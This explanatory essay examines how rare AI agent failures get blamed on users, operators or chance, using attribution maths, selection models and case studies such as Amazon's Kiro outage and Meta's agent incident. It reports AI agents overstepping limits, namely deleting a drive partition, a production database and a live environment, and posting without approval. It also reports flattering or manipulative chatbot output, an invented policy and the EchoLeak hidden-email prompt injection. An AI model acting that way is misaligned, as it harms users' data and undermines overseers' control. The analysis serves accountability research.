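# Misattribution of Rare AI Failures to Users, Operators or Chance

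## Who or what can be blamed when an AI system fails

Misattribution of an AI failure is a mistaken judgement about what caused it. The worrying cases for AI safety are rare, harmful failures that people blame on the user, the company that deployed the system, the software around it or bad luck, when the model's own tendencies contributed. Customers, regulators and the companies that train models can act only against a bad tendency they have recognised, so an unrecognised one can spread with the model. People also make the opposite mistake and blame a model for a fault in how somebody set it up.

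Google's coding agent, Antigravity, is an AI system that takes actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. A user wanted it to clear the cache of a single project, but it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts at recovery largely failed. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) list the case in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, among 695 incidents they drew from two public repositories.

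An observer could explain the lost partition in five ways. The user may have worded the request carelessly or left the agent unsupervised. The operator, meaning whoever deploys a model and sets its instructions, permissions and tools, may have given it access to far more of the disk than the job needed. The scaffold (or harness), the software that feeds the model instructions and carries out its actions, may have passed on a destructive command without any check. The loss may have been due to chance. Or the model may have a disposition (a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions) to use sweeping commands where narrow ones would do. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a report of the loss without further detail is consistent with all five.

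### The parts of a deployed system

Different people control different causes of an AI agent incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts these causes into system factors (how people built the agent), contextual factors (what it was doing, and with what tools and information) and cognitive errors (visible mistakes in its processing, such as overlooking an input).

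| Part | Who usually controls it | One way it can contribute to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model, shaped by training data and methods | Developer (the organisation that trains it) | Raters reward agreeable answers over correct ones |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Operator, often the developer itself | A careless edit changes behaviour in every conversation |
| Scaffold | Operator or a separate software firm | The agent never receives some of the error messages |
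| Tools and permissions | Operator, sometimes the user | Access goes well beyond the task |
| Task | User | The request is ambiguous |
| Information the agent reads | Website owners, email senders, attackers | A web page or email contains hidden instructions |

One party can hold several of these roles. For example, someone who runs a coding agent on a home computer often also sets its permissions, which makes them both user and operator.

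A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot known as EchoLeak involved nearly everything in the table. It let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. The scaffold did not filter the incoming instructions or the outgoing data, and the model either failed to distinguish the email from a trusted request or complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not determine which, because the public advisories omitted the details that would explain why the agent obeyed.

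A model's deployment configuration is the set of permissions, network access, instructions and safeguards it runs under. Wang and colleagues argue that the same model on the same task can fail differently under different configurations, because the configuration determines how much the agent completes before a person next checks its work. That is plausible, but they compared published incidents across many products and did not run one model under two configurations. Their evidence shows that configuration matters but doesn't show how much the model matters.

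### Two causes of the same forty failures

Suppose that models A and B each attempt 1,000 tasks under a good configuration and 1,000 under a bad one, with these invented results:

| | Good configuration | Bad configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 failures | 40 failures |
| Model B | 0 failures | 4 failures |

An operator who runs model A under the bad configuration gets 40 failures. Fixing the configuration would prevent all 40, and replacing model A with model B under the same configuration would prevent 36 (90%). The configuration and the model are therefore both contributing causes, meaning factors without which a failure would not have happened or would have been less likely.

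Because the two figures add up to 190%, the question "what percentage was the model's fault?" has no unique answer. To get shares that total 100%, one can make the two changes in turn and attribute to each the failures it removes. Switching the model first attributes 36 failures to the model and 4 to the configuration, while fixing the configuration first attributes all 40 to the configuration and none to the model. Averaging over the two orders, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value, attributes 18 to the model and 22 to the configuration. The resulting split of 45% to 55% is less definite than it looks, because it depends on a choice to average that the failures don't require.

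It makes sense for the operator to correct the configuration. But the developer has also supplied A to other operators, some of whom will make the same mistake and get ten times as many failures as they would with B. Testing under the good configuration could not have revealed this difference, because neither model fails there.

Investigators may well stop at the configuration. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, found some support for their "principle of minimal causation", which holds that people analyse a situation until they have a minimal set of sufficient causes, then ignore or dismiss the rest. The habit weakened when participants were more motivated and had to confront their own discounting. A wrong permission setting is easy to find and sounds sufficient. In the example it is not sufficient, since A completed 960 of its 1,000 tasks under the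 bad configuration without trouble.

### Kelley's covariation test

Social psychologists have a standard account of how people choose among causes like these. Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people reason as intuitive scientists. As *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction* (Cheng and Novick, 1990) restates his proposal, they attribute an effect to whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. McArthur (1972) tested the idea in *The How and What of Why* with sentences such as "John laughs at the comedian". Participants learned whether almost everyone laughs at this comedian (consensus), whether John laughs at hardly any other comedian (distinctiveness) and whether he has almost always laughed at this one before (consistency). On Kelley's account, people attribute the laughter to John if hardly anyone else laughs at this comedian but John always does,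 and he laughs at every other comedian too. They attribute it to the comedian if everybody laughs at this comedian and John always does, but he laughs at hardly any others.

With the AI system in John's place and the setting in the comedian's, Kelley's three main patterns look like this:

| Do other systems fail in this setting? | Does this system fail in other settings? | Does it fail here again? | Likely cause |
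|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The system |
| Yes | No | Yes | The setting |
| No | No | No | Circumstance, or chance |

One rare failure can't answer any of the three questions, because each concerns something other than the event itself. Trying each comparison once hardly helps. Model A fails in 4% of tasks under the bad configuration, so a single rerun succeeds 96% of the time. A single run with B succeeds 99.6% of the time, and A never fails under the good configuration. An observer who makes all three checks will therefore get three clean results about 96 times in 100. That outcome matches the bottom row of the table, so the observer will attribute the failure to chance, even though A fails ten times as often as B. It takes 74 reruns to have a 95% probability of seeing A fail even once more, and 748 for B, which is why investigators need controlled reruns (repeating a situation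 many times while changing one factor).

A failure can result from both chance and the model's disposition. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a disposition to fail often takes the form of a failure rate, and the model still has that disposition when it happens not to fail.

Even people who have the comparisons may neglect the most useful one. In McArthur's experiment, according to Cheng and Novick, consistency accounted for 20% of the variance in what people blamed, distinctiveness for 10% and consensus for only 3%. For an AI failure, consensus means how other models behave in the same setting. Cheng and Novick doubted that this neglect was a defect of reasoning, because the three facts cover only some of the possible combinations of person, stimulus and occasion, and participants had to assume the rest. In their own experiment, they took the fuller information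 into account and found the inferences unbiased. If they are right, better data would improve judgments about AI incidents more than better reasoning would. However, McArthur's participants were Yale undergraduates judging one-line stories about people, so applying the results to software relies on analogy.

### Who speaks first

The organisations that hold the data on a failure also have a stake in who is blamed for it. Developers and operators hold the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the records of recent changes, while Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases depend on news coverage and voluntary submissions. Developers may also keep logs only briefly or not at all. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally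 stored nothing.

A user who has lost files wants help or compensation and has little reason to emphasize the permissions they clicked through. An operator talking to its own customers benefits from blaming something it can say it has fixed, such as a wrong setting or an employee's mistake. In a dispute with its supplier, the same operator would rather blame the model. The maker of the scaffold can blame either the model or the operator. A developer that sells one model to thousands of operators loses least if one of them is at fault, and Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

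A company's explanation of a failure can be true even if the company has a motive for giving it. When xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025, xAI blamed a change to the system prompt, which is a good explanation of that behaviour. The same spring, OpenAI went against its apparent interest when it blamed its own training changes for making its GPT-4o model overly flattering. Each change had looked beneficial separately.

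AI agents also generate accounts of their failures. After Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database in July 2025, it wrote that it had done so without permission during a freeze on changes. Such a statement is weak evidence of cause, even if it reads as a confession, because a model's stated reasoning does not always match the process behind its actions.

### Crumple zones and many hands

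In early accounts of a failure, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her leading case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators, thinking the system had too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline, when coverage drew on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the regulator. Later investigations described poor design and neglected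 maintenance, but the initial account persisted. Coverage of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 was similar. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected and the pilots had mishandled the stall. News reports led with the pilots and only later mentioned that Airbus had already begun replacing those sensors on other aircraft.

Sometimes the human was at fault. Elish accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island led to the accident and made it worse. Her example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is harder to reconcile with her thesis. Days after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not to blame. A preliminary federal report then described software that had misrecognised the pedestrian and a factory braking system that Uber's software disabled. But the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport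 accidents, eventually concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

This case resembles the two-by-two example. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the fatal collision, and so, by the expectation Elish reports, would the brakes if they had been enabled. Calling one factor the probable cause and the others contributing ranks them in a way these counterfactuals don't support. The person's degree of control also matters. The Uber driver could have watched the road, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island lacked a gauge they needed.

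Sometimes nobody is blamed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, using examples such as the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software error led to massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish uses the same machine as a counterexample to her own pattern. The technicians escaped blame because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. Within the manufacturer, responsibility was still divided among programmers and executives. AI agents add contributors outside the developer's firm, since a scaffold maker, an operator and a user may each have supplied a necessary condition for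 the failure. Nissenbaum also listed "blaming the computer" as a separate barrier to accountability. This is the opposite error, in which people excuse themselves by blaming the machine.

### How blame affects which models spread

When people blame a model for a failure, the responses of customers, investors and regulators can affect which models people keep using and building, as can developers' decisions to retrain or withdraw a model. The selection signal is the difference in how models are treated because of differences in the failures attributed to them. It shrinks when people blame users, operators or chance instead.

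Customers react quickly but often see only the operator. An AI support agent at Cursor, a coding-tool company, answered customers under the name "Sam" and explained a login bug by citing a nonexistent policy. Wang and colleagues record public complaints and reports of cancelled subscriptions in response. The cancellations hurt Cursor, but the developer of the model behind Sam would lose business only if Cursor then changed supplier.

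Investors decide how much a developer can spend on its next model, and an investor who attributes an incident to one customer's misconfiguration has no reason to change the developer's valuation. Regulators can demand evidence that neither customers nor investors have. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, those reports would include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not yet described how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on. A provider could meet the formal requirement by reporting the first cause that seems sufficient, without addressing the model's role.

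Developers can address a failure most directly, because retraining can change the model's disposition to produce it. Developers and operators also have simpler remedies. During a two-hour conversation in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of sessions. This kept users out of the long conversations in which the behaviour had appeared, but did not change the model's tendency to behave that way in them.

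## How misplaced blame weakens selection: a model with numbers

A short calculation shows roughly how strong the selection signal could be, and how much of it is lost when people blame something other than the model. Suppose several AI models compete for the same kind of work, and model i's disposition contributes to zᵢ serious failures per million tasks. Observers recognise the model's part in a share a of those failures (the attribution share) and blame only the user, the operator or bad luck for the rest. If a = 0.1, they recognise the model's part in one failure out of ten. They also wrongly blame the model for n failures per million tasks in which its disposition played no part. Its record therefore contains a·zᵢ + n failures per million tasks.

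Observers can blame the same failure on both the model and the operator, so the attribution share is not the model's portion of a fixed total.

Customers respond to the record. From one period to the next (a quarter, say), each model's use changes by a growth factor:

wᵢ = 1 − c(a·zᵢ + n)

Here c measures how strongly customers react. At c = 0.01, each charged failure per million tasks reduces a model's use by 1% per period. "Customers" stands for everyone whose decisions affect how widely a model spreads, including investors and regulators. The numbers are invented, and the reaction is linear only because that is easiest to work with.

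### The Price equation

Around 1970 the population geneticist George Price derived a general equation for selection. Under this equation, selection changes a trait's average by the covariance between the trait and growth, divided by average growth. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If models that fail more often grow more slowly, the covariance is negative and the average failure rate falls. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes Price's statement that the mathematics applies "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general", so it can describe a market.

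The derivation is short. Let qᵢ be model i's share of all use and w̄ the average growth factor. After one period the model's share is qᵢ·wᵢ/w̄, so the share has changed by qᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1). Multiplying each model's change by its failure rate and adding up gives the change in the average failure rate:

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1)zᵢ = Cov(w, z)/w̄

Now put the growth factor into the covariance. The terms 1 and c·n drop out because they are the same for every model. What remains is −c·a times the covariance of z with itself, which is its variance:

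Δz̄ = −c·a·Var(z)/w̄

The full equation has a second term for changes in each model's failure rate, such as those that follow retraining. This term is zero if the models don't change.

Critics have called the Price equation a tautology. Frank also used the word, to mean a formal equivalence that can expose hidden relations, and he rejects the charge that such an equivalence is trivial. He grants that the equation alone cannot describe selection over many periods. That requires further assumptions, here that a, c and the failure rates stay constant. The equation also can't show whether customers behave as assumed in the growth factor.

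Suppose two models have equal market shares, the riskier with z = 4 and the safer with z = 1, and that c = 0.01 and n = 0. The average failure rate is 2.5 and the variance is 2.25. With full attribution (a = 1), the growth factors are 0.96 and 0.99, and the average failure rate falls by about 0.023 per period. With a = 0.1, it falls by about 0.0023. If nothing else changes, the riskier model's share drops from a half to a tenth in 72 periods with full attribution and in 731 periods with a = 0.1. If each period is a quarter, this takes about 18 years and 183 years, respectively.

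Even the faster of these is far too slow to matter for products that developers replace within a year or two, though a larger c would speed it up. Because c and a appear only multiplied together, an attribution share of 0.1 would be fully offset if customers reacted ten times as strongly to the failures they do recognise. But if every model on the market has the same bad disposition, the variance is zero, and neither stronger reactions nor perfect attribution would change the average.

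### How much evidence an observer needs

Many buyers and regulators will act only once they are reasonably sure that one model is worse than another. Suppose each of the two models completes N million tasks. Observers can expect to charge N(4a + n) failures to the riskier model and N(a + n) to the safer one, a difference of 3aN. Counts of rare, independent events have a variance roughly equal to their mean, so the standard error of the difference is √(N(5a + 2n)). A common rule of thumb treats a difference of two standard errors as more than luck. Setting 3aN equal to two standard errors and solving for N gives:

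N = 4(5a + 2n)/(9a²)

| Attribution share (a) | Wrongly charged failures per million tasks (n) | Million tasks needed per model (N) | Expected charges, riskier and safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 8.9 and 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 22 | 8.9 and 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 12 and 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 67 | 60 and 40 |

Without wrong charges, cutting the attribution share a from 1 to 0.1 only makes the same evidence take ten times as long to collect. Wrong charges also dilute that evidence. In the bottom row, the riskier model is charged with only one and a half times as many failures as the safer model, although it fails four times as often. When n = 0.5, the same cut in a multiplies the required number of tasks by 25, and the multiple approaches 100 as n grows.

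These figures are optimistic. The calculation treats the counts as normally distributed, which is crude when one count is about two. An observer with exactly N million tasks per model also has only an even chance of seeing a gap of at least two standard errors, because that is the expected gap. Doubling the number of tasks raises the chance to about 80%.

Few observers see close to this many tasks. An operator that ran 100,000 tasks a month on each model would need 22 months to detect the difference in the table's best case and about 56 years in the worst. Only someone who pools reports from many operators could hope to detect it while both models are still on sale.

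Wrong charges weaken selection through this delay. They don't appear in the top line of the selection formula, so customers who react to each report as it arrives would move towards the safer model at nearly the same average speed whatever the value of n, though more erratically. Customers who wait for convincing evidence would hardly move at all.

### Reputation when the evidence is noisy

Economists have studied a related problem in which customers learn about a firm from imperfect signals. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that a player cannot keep a permanent reputation for behaviour that isn't credible. In their model, a long-lived player, such as a firm, faces a succession of others who each play once and see only a noisy public signal of its actions. The long-lived player is either a committed type that always acts the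 same way or a normal type that acts in its own interest.

In the proof, once customers have mostly made up their minds, one more bad signal hardly changes their view, so a single lapse does the firm almost no harm. The normal firm therefore lapses now and then, and over time customers learn from its many small lapses that it is the normal firm. A developer with a good reputation is in a similar position if customers know that agent failures often have other causes, since they can attribute the next failure to the setting.

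In the long run, though, this theory gives more reason for hope than the table, because customers do learn what kind of firm they face. Cripps and colleagues note that reputations last only if something keeps renewing customers' uncertainty. New releases of AI models renew it because each version may have a different disposition. Evidence about the last version then counts for less, and observers must gather much of it again.

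Learning also depends on Cripps and colleagues' stated assumption that, given enough signals, customers could work out any fixed action from the signals' frequencies. This assumption fails when attribution shares differ between models. A model with z = 4 and a = 0.1 and another with z = 0.4 and a = 1 both have 0.4 charged failures per million tasks. The first fails ten times as often, but no number of such records can distinguish them. An observer would need to estimate a for each model from some other source.

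### Selection for deniability

Suppose the riskier model tends to fail in ways that look like someone else's mistake, so a = 0.1, while the safer one fails in obvious ways, so a = 0.6. Observers then attribute 0.4 failures per million tasks to the riskier model and 0.6 to the safer one. With c = 0.01 and n = 0, the growth factors are 0.996 and 0.994, and the average failure rate rises by about 0.0015 per period. Since the riskier model fails four times as often, it gains share whenever its value of a is less than a quarter of the safer model's.

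Under these conditions, a model has an advantage if its failures are easy to blame on something else. If two models both have z = 4 but one has a = 0.1 and the other a = 0.6, the first gains share and the average attribution share falls by about 0.0025 per period. A model's record depends on the product of a and z, so halving either helps its developer equally. Halving z may take months of research into a rare behaviour, while halving a may require only shorter log retention or a confirmation box that makes the user formally responsible for each action. The advantage can also arise without anyone intending it. A model that mostly fails when requests are ambiguous or permissions are too broad will have a low attribution share because there is always another explanation for its failures.

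Stronger reactions don't help here, because the attribution shares are unequal and a tenfold increase in c makes the riskier model spread about ten times as fast. They would compensate for a low attribution share that was the same for all models.

A simulation in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) gives a similar result. Simulated models reproduced according to their scores on an alignment test, which matched their true value imperfectly. Between 19% and 21% of the models' "beliefs" ended up harmful but high-scoring, almost regardless of how aggressively the simulation selected on the scores. As the correlation between score and true value rose from 0 to 1, that share fell from 35% to zero. The beliefs are pairs of random numbers, so the results illustrate the logic of selecting on a poor measure but are not evidence about actual AI systems.

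### The minimum accuracy of blame

A low attribution share can reverse selection even if it is the same for every model. If the riskier model is also quicker or cheaper, that advantage might add 0.01 to its growth factor each period. With full attribution, its growth factor is then 0.97 against 0.99 for the safer model, so it still loses share. With a = 0.1, the growth factors are 1.006 and 0.999, so it gains share. The break-even point is a = 1/3, so the riskier model gains share whenever observers recognise the model's part in less than a third of the failures.

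In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced an extreme version of this with real language models. They put 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, which differed only in their system prompts, in a market for answers to arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a top earner's. In one market, agents paid for every token (a small chunk of text) they wrote, and wrong answers cost nothing. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy across ten runs fell from 37% to 10%. In another market, which fined wrong answers and ignored length, accuracy rose to 94%.

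Careful working takes more text, so prompts that led to short, careless answers did well when only text cost money. The agents didn't know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have gamed the rule deliberately. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random as a control, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though the rise wasn't statistically significant, so rewording the prompts doesn't explain the collapse. They studied frequent arithmetic errors and charged agents for all of them or none, but the experiment shows that selection can make an uncharged fault more common when avoiding it has a drawback that customers notice.

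Two theoretical models quantify how accurate blame has to be. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model competing AI lineages, which are families of systems that share a training recipe or weights. A system can either serve humans, which leaves it less able to spread, or put all its effort into spreading. Humans reward or rescue a helpful system with probability s and one devoted to spreading with probability 1 − s. The difference between these probabilities, 2s − 1, plays the same role as the attribution share.

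Selection favours fully helpful lineages if that difference times the reward is at least as large as the resources used in helping. If helping uses 10% of a system's resources and the reward is worth 20%, humans must direct their rewards correctly at least 75% of the time. If humans give no rewards and only rescue systems after shared breakdowns, some helpfulness can still survive because it works as insurance. But when breakdowns occur in 2% of periods and helping still uses 10% of resources, Lo and Zhao's formula requires an accuracy above 85.5%, even for lineages that cannot recover by themselves. Lo and Zhao describe such thresholds as theoretical conditions and do not offer them as forecasts.

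Their basic model excludes deniability because humans judge every lineage with the same accuracy. They add it separately by letting some lineages give up some fitness to appear compliant. When human evaluation is imperfect, very heavy penalties can then favour these lineages, because humans still penalise genuinely compliant ones by mistake.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which the press assigns blame. Careful news outlets correctly identify a developer as safe or unsafe with probability q. If all users follow these outlets, the payoffs imply that safe development is more profitable than unsafe development only when (2q − 1) times the value of winning a user exceeds the extra cost of safety. With the paper's standard values of 0.4 for winning a user and 0.1 for the cost of safety, the outlets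 must be right more than 62.5% of the time.

### Group blame

Some people react to a failure by thinking worse of AI in general. In the two-model example, suppose the public blames AI as a whole for every failure, so that each model is blamed for the average of 2.5 failures per million tasks. Both growth factors are then 0.975. The average under perfect attribution is the same, so the industry loses just as much business, but the riskier model keeps half the market. Lo and Zhao prove the equivalent result for their lineages: when humans treat helpful and self-directed systems alike, selection favours zero helpfulness, however generous the humans are.

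The developer of the riskier model also has less reason to improve it. Under individual blame, cutting its failure rate from 4 to 1 would raise its growth factor by 0.03. Under group blame, the same improvement would raise it by 0.015 and give a rival that did nothing the same benefit. With ten equal developers, the one that did the work would gain a tenth as much as under individual blame. Group blame could still improve safety if it led developers to agree on a common standard or a government to impose one. Failure rates would then fall across the industry without any model losing share to another.

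### Who pays for accurate blame

The calculation takes the attribution share as given, but someone has to investigate the failures. In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model, users must pay for careful reporting, and this makes safety unstable. When most products are safe, users save the money and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then prosper until information is worth paying for again. With careful outlets right 90% of the time, 38.6% of more than 1.1 million starting mixes of strategies ended with every developer unsafe and no user willing to adopt. Safe development recovered from that state in simulations of smaller populations where players occasionally tried new strategies at random.

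This is a particular problem for rare failures, because a customer who has seen no serious failure for a year has little reason to fund investigations. The attribution share may therefore be lowest when a rare disposition first causes a failure. Lo and Zhao add that if everybody benefits equally from careful judgements about AI systems, those who do the work of making them do worse than those who don't, and the practice dies out. Similarly, an operator that spends money tracing a failure to its model and publishes the result helps its competitors choose a supplier. Public bodies can pay for this work instead, but they still need the power to act on what they find. *Trust or Check?* (2026) describes a repeated game in which users decide how often to monitor a system, and weak enforcement allows unsafe development to persist or even dominate.

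### Severity, single cases and repairs

Customers may care more about how bad failures are than how many there are. If one failure in ten does 100 times as much damage as each of the others, a few large losses dominate the totals, so an observer comparing total damage needs about eight times as many tasks (with perfect attribution, 19 million instead of 2.2 million). But people investigate large losses more thoroughly, which should raise the attribution share for the failures that matter most.

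One clear case can also achieve more than a long record. In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to help the cheese stick. A post about it spread widely and, as Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recount, the backlash led Google to adjust the feature. The failure was unusually easy to attribute because it came from an ordinary search, with no third-party operator or careless permission to blame. Where the cause is less obvious, a controlled rerun can help identify it. In the earlier example, models A and B fail 4% and 0.4% of the time under the bad configuration, so their failure rates would differ by two standard errors after about 130 runs each. Investigators who know which situation to repeat therefore need only a tiny fraction of the evidence a market needs.

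Blaming operators can make AI safer. If operators respond to criticism by correcting their settings, and this prevents 5% of both models' failures, the average failure rate falls from 2.5 to 2.375. That is more than five times the improvement that a period of selection achieves with perfect attribution. As with model A, though, the disposition remains and can cause failures when another operator makes the same mistake.

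Developers can also reduce failures by retraining their models, an effect captured by the second term of the Price equation. Lowering the riskier model's failure rate from 4 to 3.9 reduces the market average by 0.05, about twice the effect of one period of fully informed selection. The developer might find the fault in its own tests before any customer notices it. But misplaced blame also weakens the incentive to retrain. The reduction from 4 to 3.9 would increase the model's growth factor by 0.001 with full attribution but by only 0.0001 with a = 0.1, so a developer that responds only to commercial pressure has a tenth of the incentive to make it. A developer that believes its own public explanation that the customer had the wrong settings may never look for the disposition behind the failure.

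## Coding agents that deleted live systems: Amazon and PocketOS

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, the newspaper's account came from four people familiar with the matter, who described a 13-hour interruption.

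### Amazon's explanation

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, denying that AI was the cause and blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said someone had set up a role (a set of permissions) wrongly, and argued that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual change. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). Amazon called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" and the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

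Much of this is reasonable, because a role with fewer permissions would have stopped the deletion whether a person or an AI attempted it. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, said that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands, with or without AI, in production (the live system customers use).

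Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the outage was at least the second disruption in recent months to involve the company's AI tools. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention. Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. This time the agent reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer it was working for, so it could make the change without that approval. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that the agent had made this one.

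Several facts remain in dispute. AWS called the event "brief" in a statement to Reuters, whose report The Standard carried. Amazon said the claim of a second incident at AWS was "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. TechTarget observed that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

Amazon's rebuttal also leaves out whether the engineer approved the deletion. If Kiro presented its plan and the engineer agreed, the engineer made a serious mistake. If somebody had set Kiro to act without asking, the engineer may have learned of the plan only when the service went down. "User error" covers both cases, but the agent would have played a much larger part in the second.

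Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. A second engineer can stop a bad deletion by a person or an agent, so this remedy is sensible on either explanation and isn't evidence about the cause. Amazon announced no change to Kiro. It didn't name the language model Kiro was running either, so outsiders who suspected the model would not have known which one to avoid.

### How often an engineer would have done the same

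Amazon's claim that the same issue could occur with any tool is about what is possible, whereas attribution depends on how often it happens. Suppose an agent with these permissions, faced with this fault, deletes the environment at a rate r_A, and engineers with the same permissions do so at a rate r_E. Giving the agent's work to engineers would then avoid this share of its deletions:

(r_A − r_E)/r_A

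If both rates are 1 in 1,000, the share is zero and "coincidence" is the right word. If the agent's rate is 1 in 100 and the engineers' rate is 1 in 10,000, the share is 99%. Amazon's claim is true in both cases because it requires only that r_E is above zero.

Comparing Kiro with other coding agents would also be useful. If they all delete the environment about once in 100 attempts, an operator would gain nothing by switching suppliers and should restrict all of them. If only Kiro does, the fault lies in Kiro's scaffold or its underlying model.

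Judging Kiro by the number of outages it was involved in would be unfair to Amazon, which had set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool. If agents made 60% of all changes and were as safe as engineers, they would be involved in about 60% of outages by chance. One or two such outages are therefore weak evidence against Kiro, and weaker still as more staff use it. A fair comparison would count outages per change and adjust for the type of work, because engineers may give agents easier or harder jobs than they do themselves. Amazon both makes and operates the tool, so it is well placed to make this comparison, but its rebuttal contains no rates.

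Quinn (2026), who advises companies on their AWS bills, could not recall AWS ever demanding that the Financial Times correct its coverage of a routine disruption. Yet once AI was involved, Amazon demanded two corrections in three weeks. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn accused Amazon of pressing its staff to use AI tools and then blaming them for not supervising the tools properly. If Quinn is right, the engineer was a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system they only partly controlled.

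The pattern has a more innocent explanation, though. Newspapers seldom cover a fault in a cost-reporting tool unless AI is involved, so Amazon would have had few earlier reports to correct. Amazon did blame a bug in its own automation software for a far more serious 15-hour outage in October 2025, as Engadget noted. But it sells subscriptions to Kiro, so it had a stronger commercial reason to defend the agent than the automation software.

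The rebuttal changed at least some of the coverage. Slashdot's *Was an Amazon Service Taken Down By Its AI Coding Bot?* is titled as a question and opens with Amazon's denial, but Futurism later stated as fact that Amazon's coding tool had caused at least two AWS outages. Neither outlet had the rates needed to justify confidence either way.

### Wrong advice at Amazon and Meta

Amazon's second rebuttal, in March 2026, concerned a series of outages on its shopping site and app. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC and the Financial Times, reported that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before a staff meeting about the outages. That person could have been trying to protect the tools or correcting an early guess.

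According to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let a user error spread too far. If the engineer would not have made the change without the advice, the tool and the wiki were both contributing causes. An engineer who read the outdated page directly might have made the same mistake.

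A similar incident occurred at Meta the same month. An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to view. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale, according to Futurism, which drew on reporting by The Information and The Verge.

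A Meta spokesperson said that no user data had been mishandled and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson added that the engineer who relied on the answer knew it came from a bot and could have prevented the incident by knowing better or making other checks. That is probably true, but the agent might also have prevented it by waiting for approval before posting, because the engineer who had consulted it would have had a chance to catch the error. Posting without approval was an action, which Meta's explanation does not mention.

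Harm from an agent's bad advice is easier to blame on a user than a deletion is, because a person has to act on the advice before it does damage. Even if a model gives bad advice more often than its rivals, its failures will still involve an employee who should have checked the advice. As with a deletion, the useful figure is how often competent employees act on wrong answers from this agent compared with wrong answers from colleagues or other tools.

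### The deletion at PocketOS

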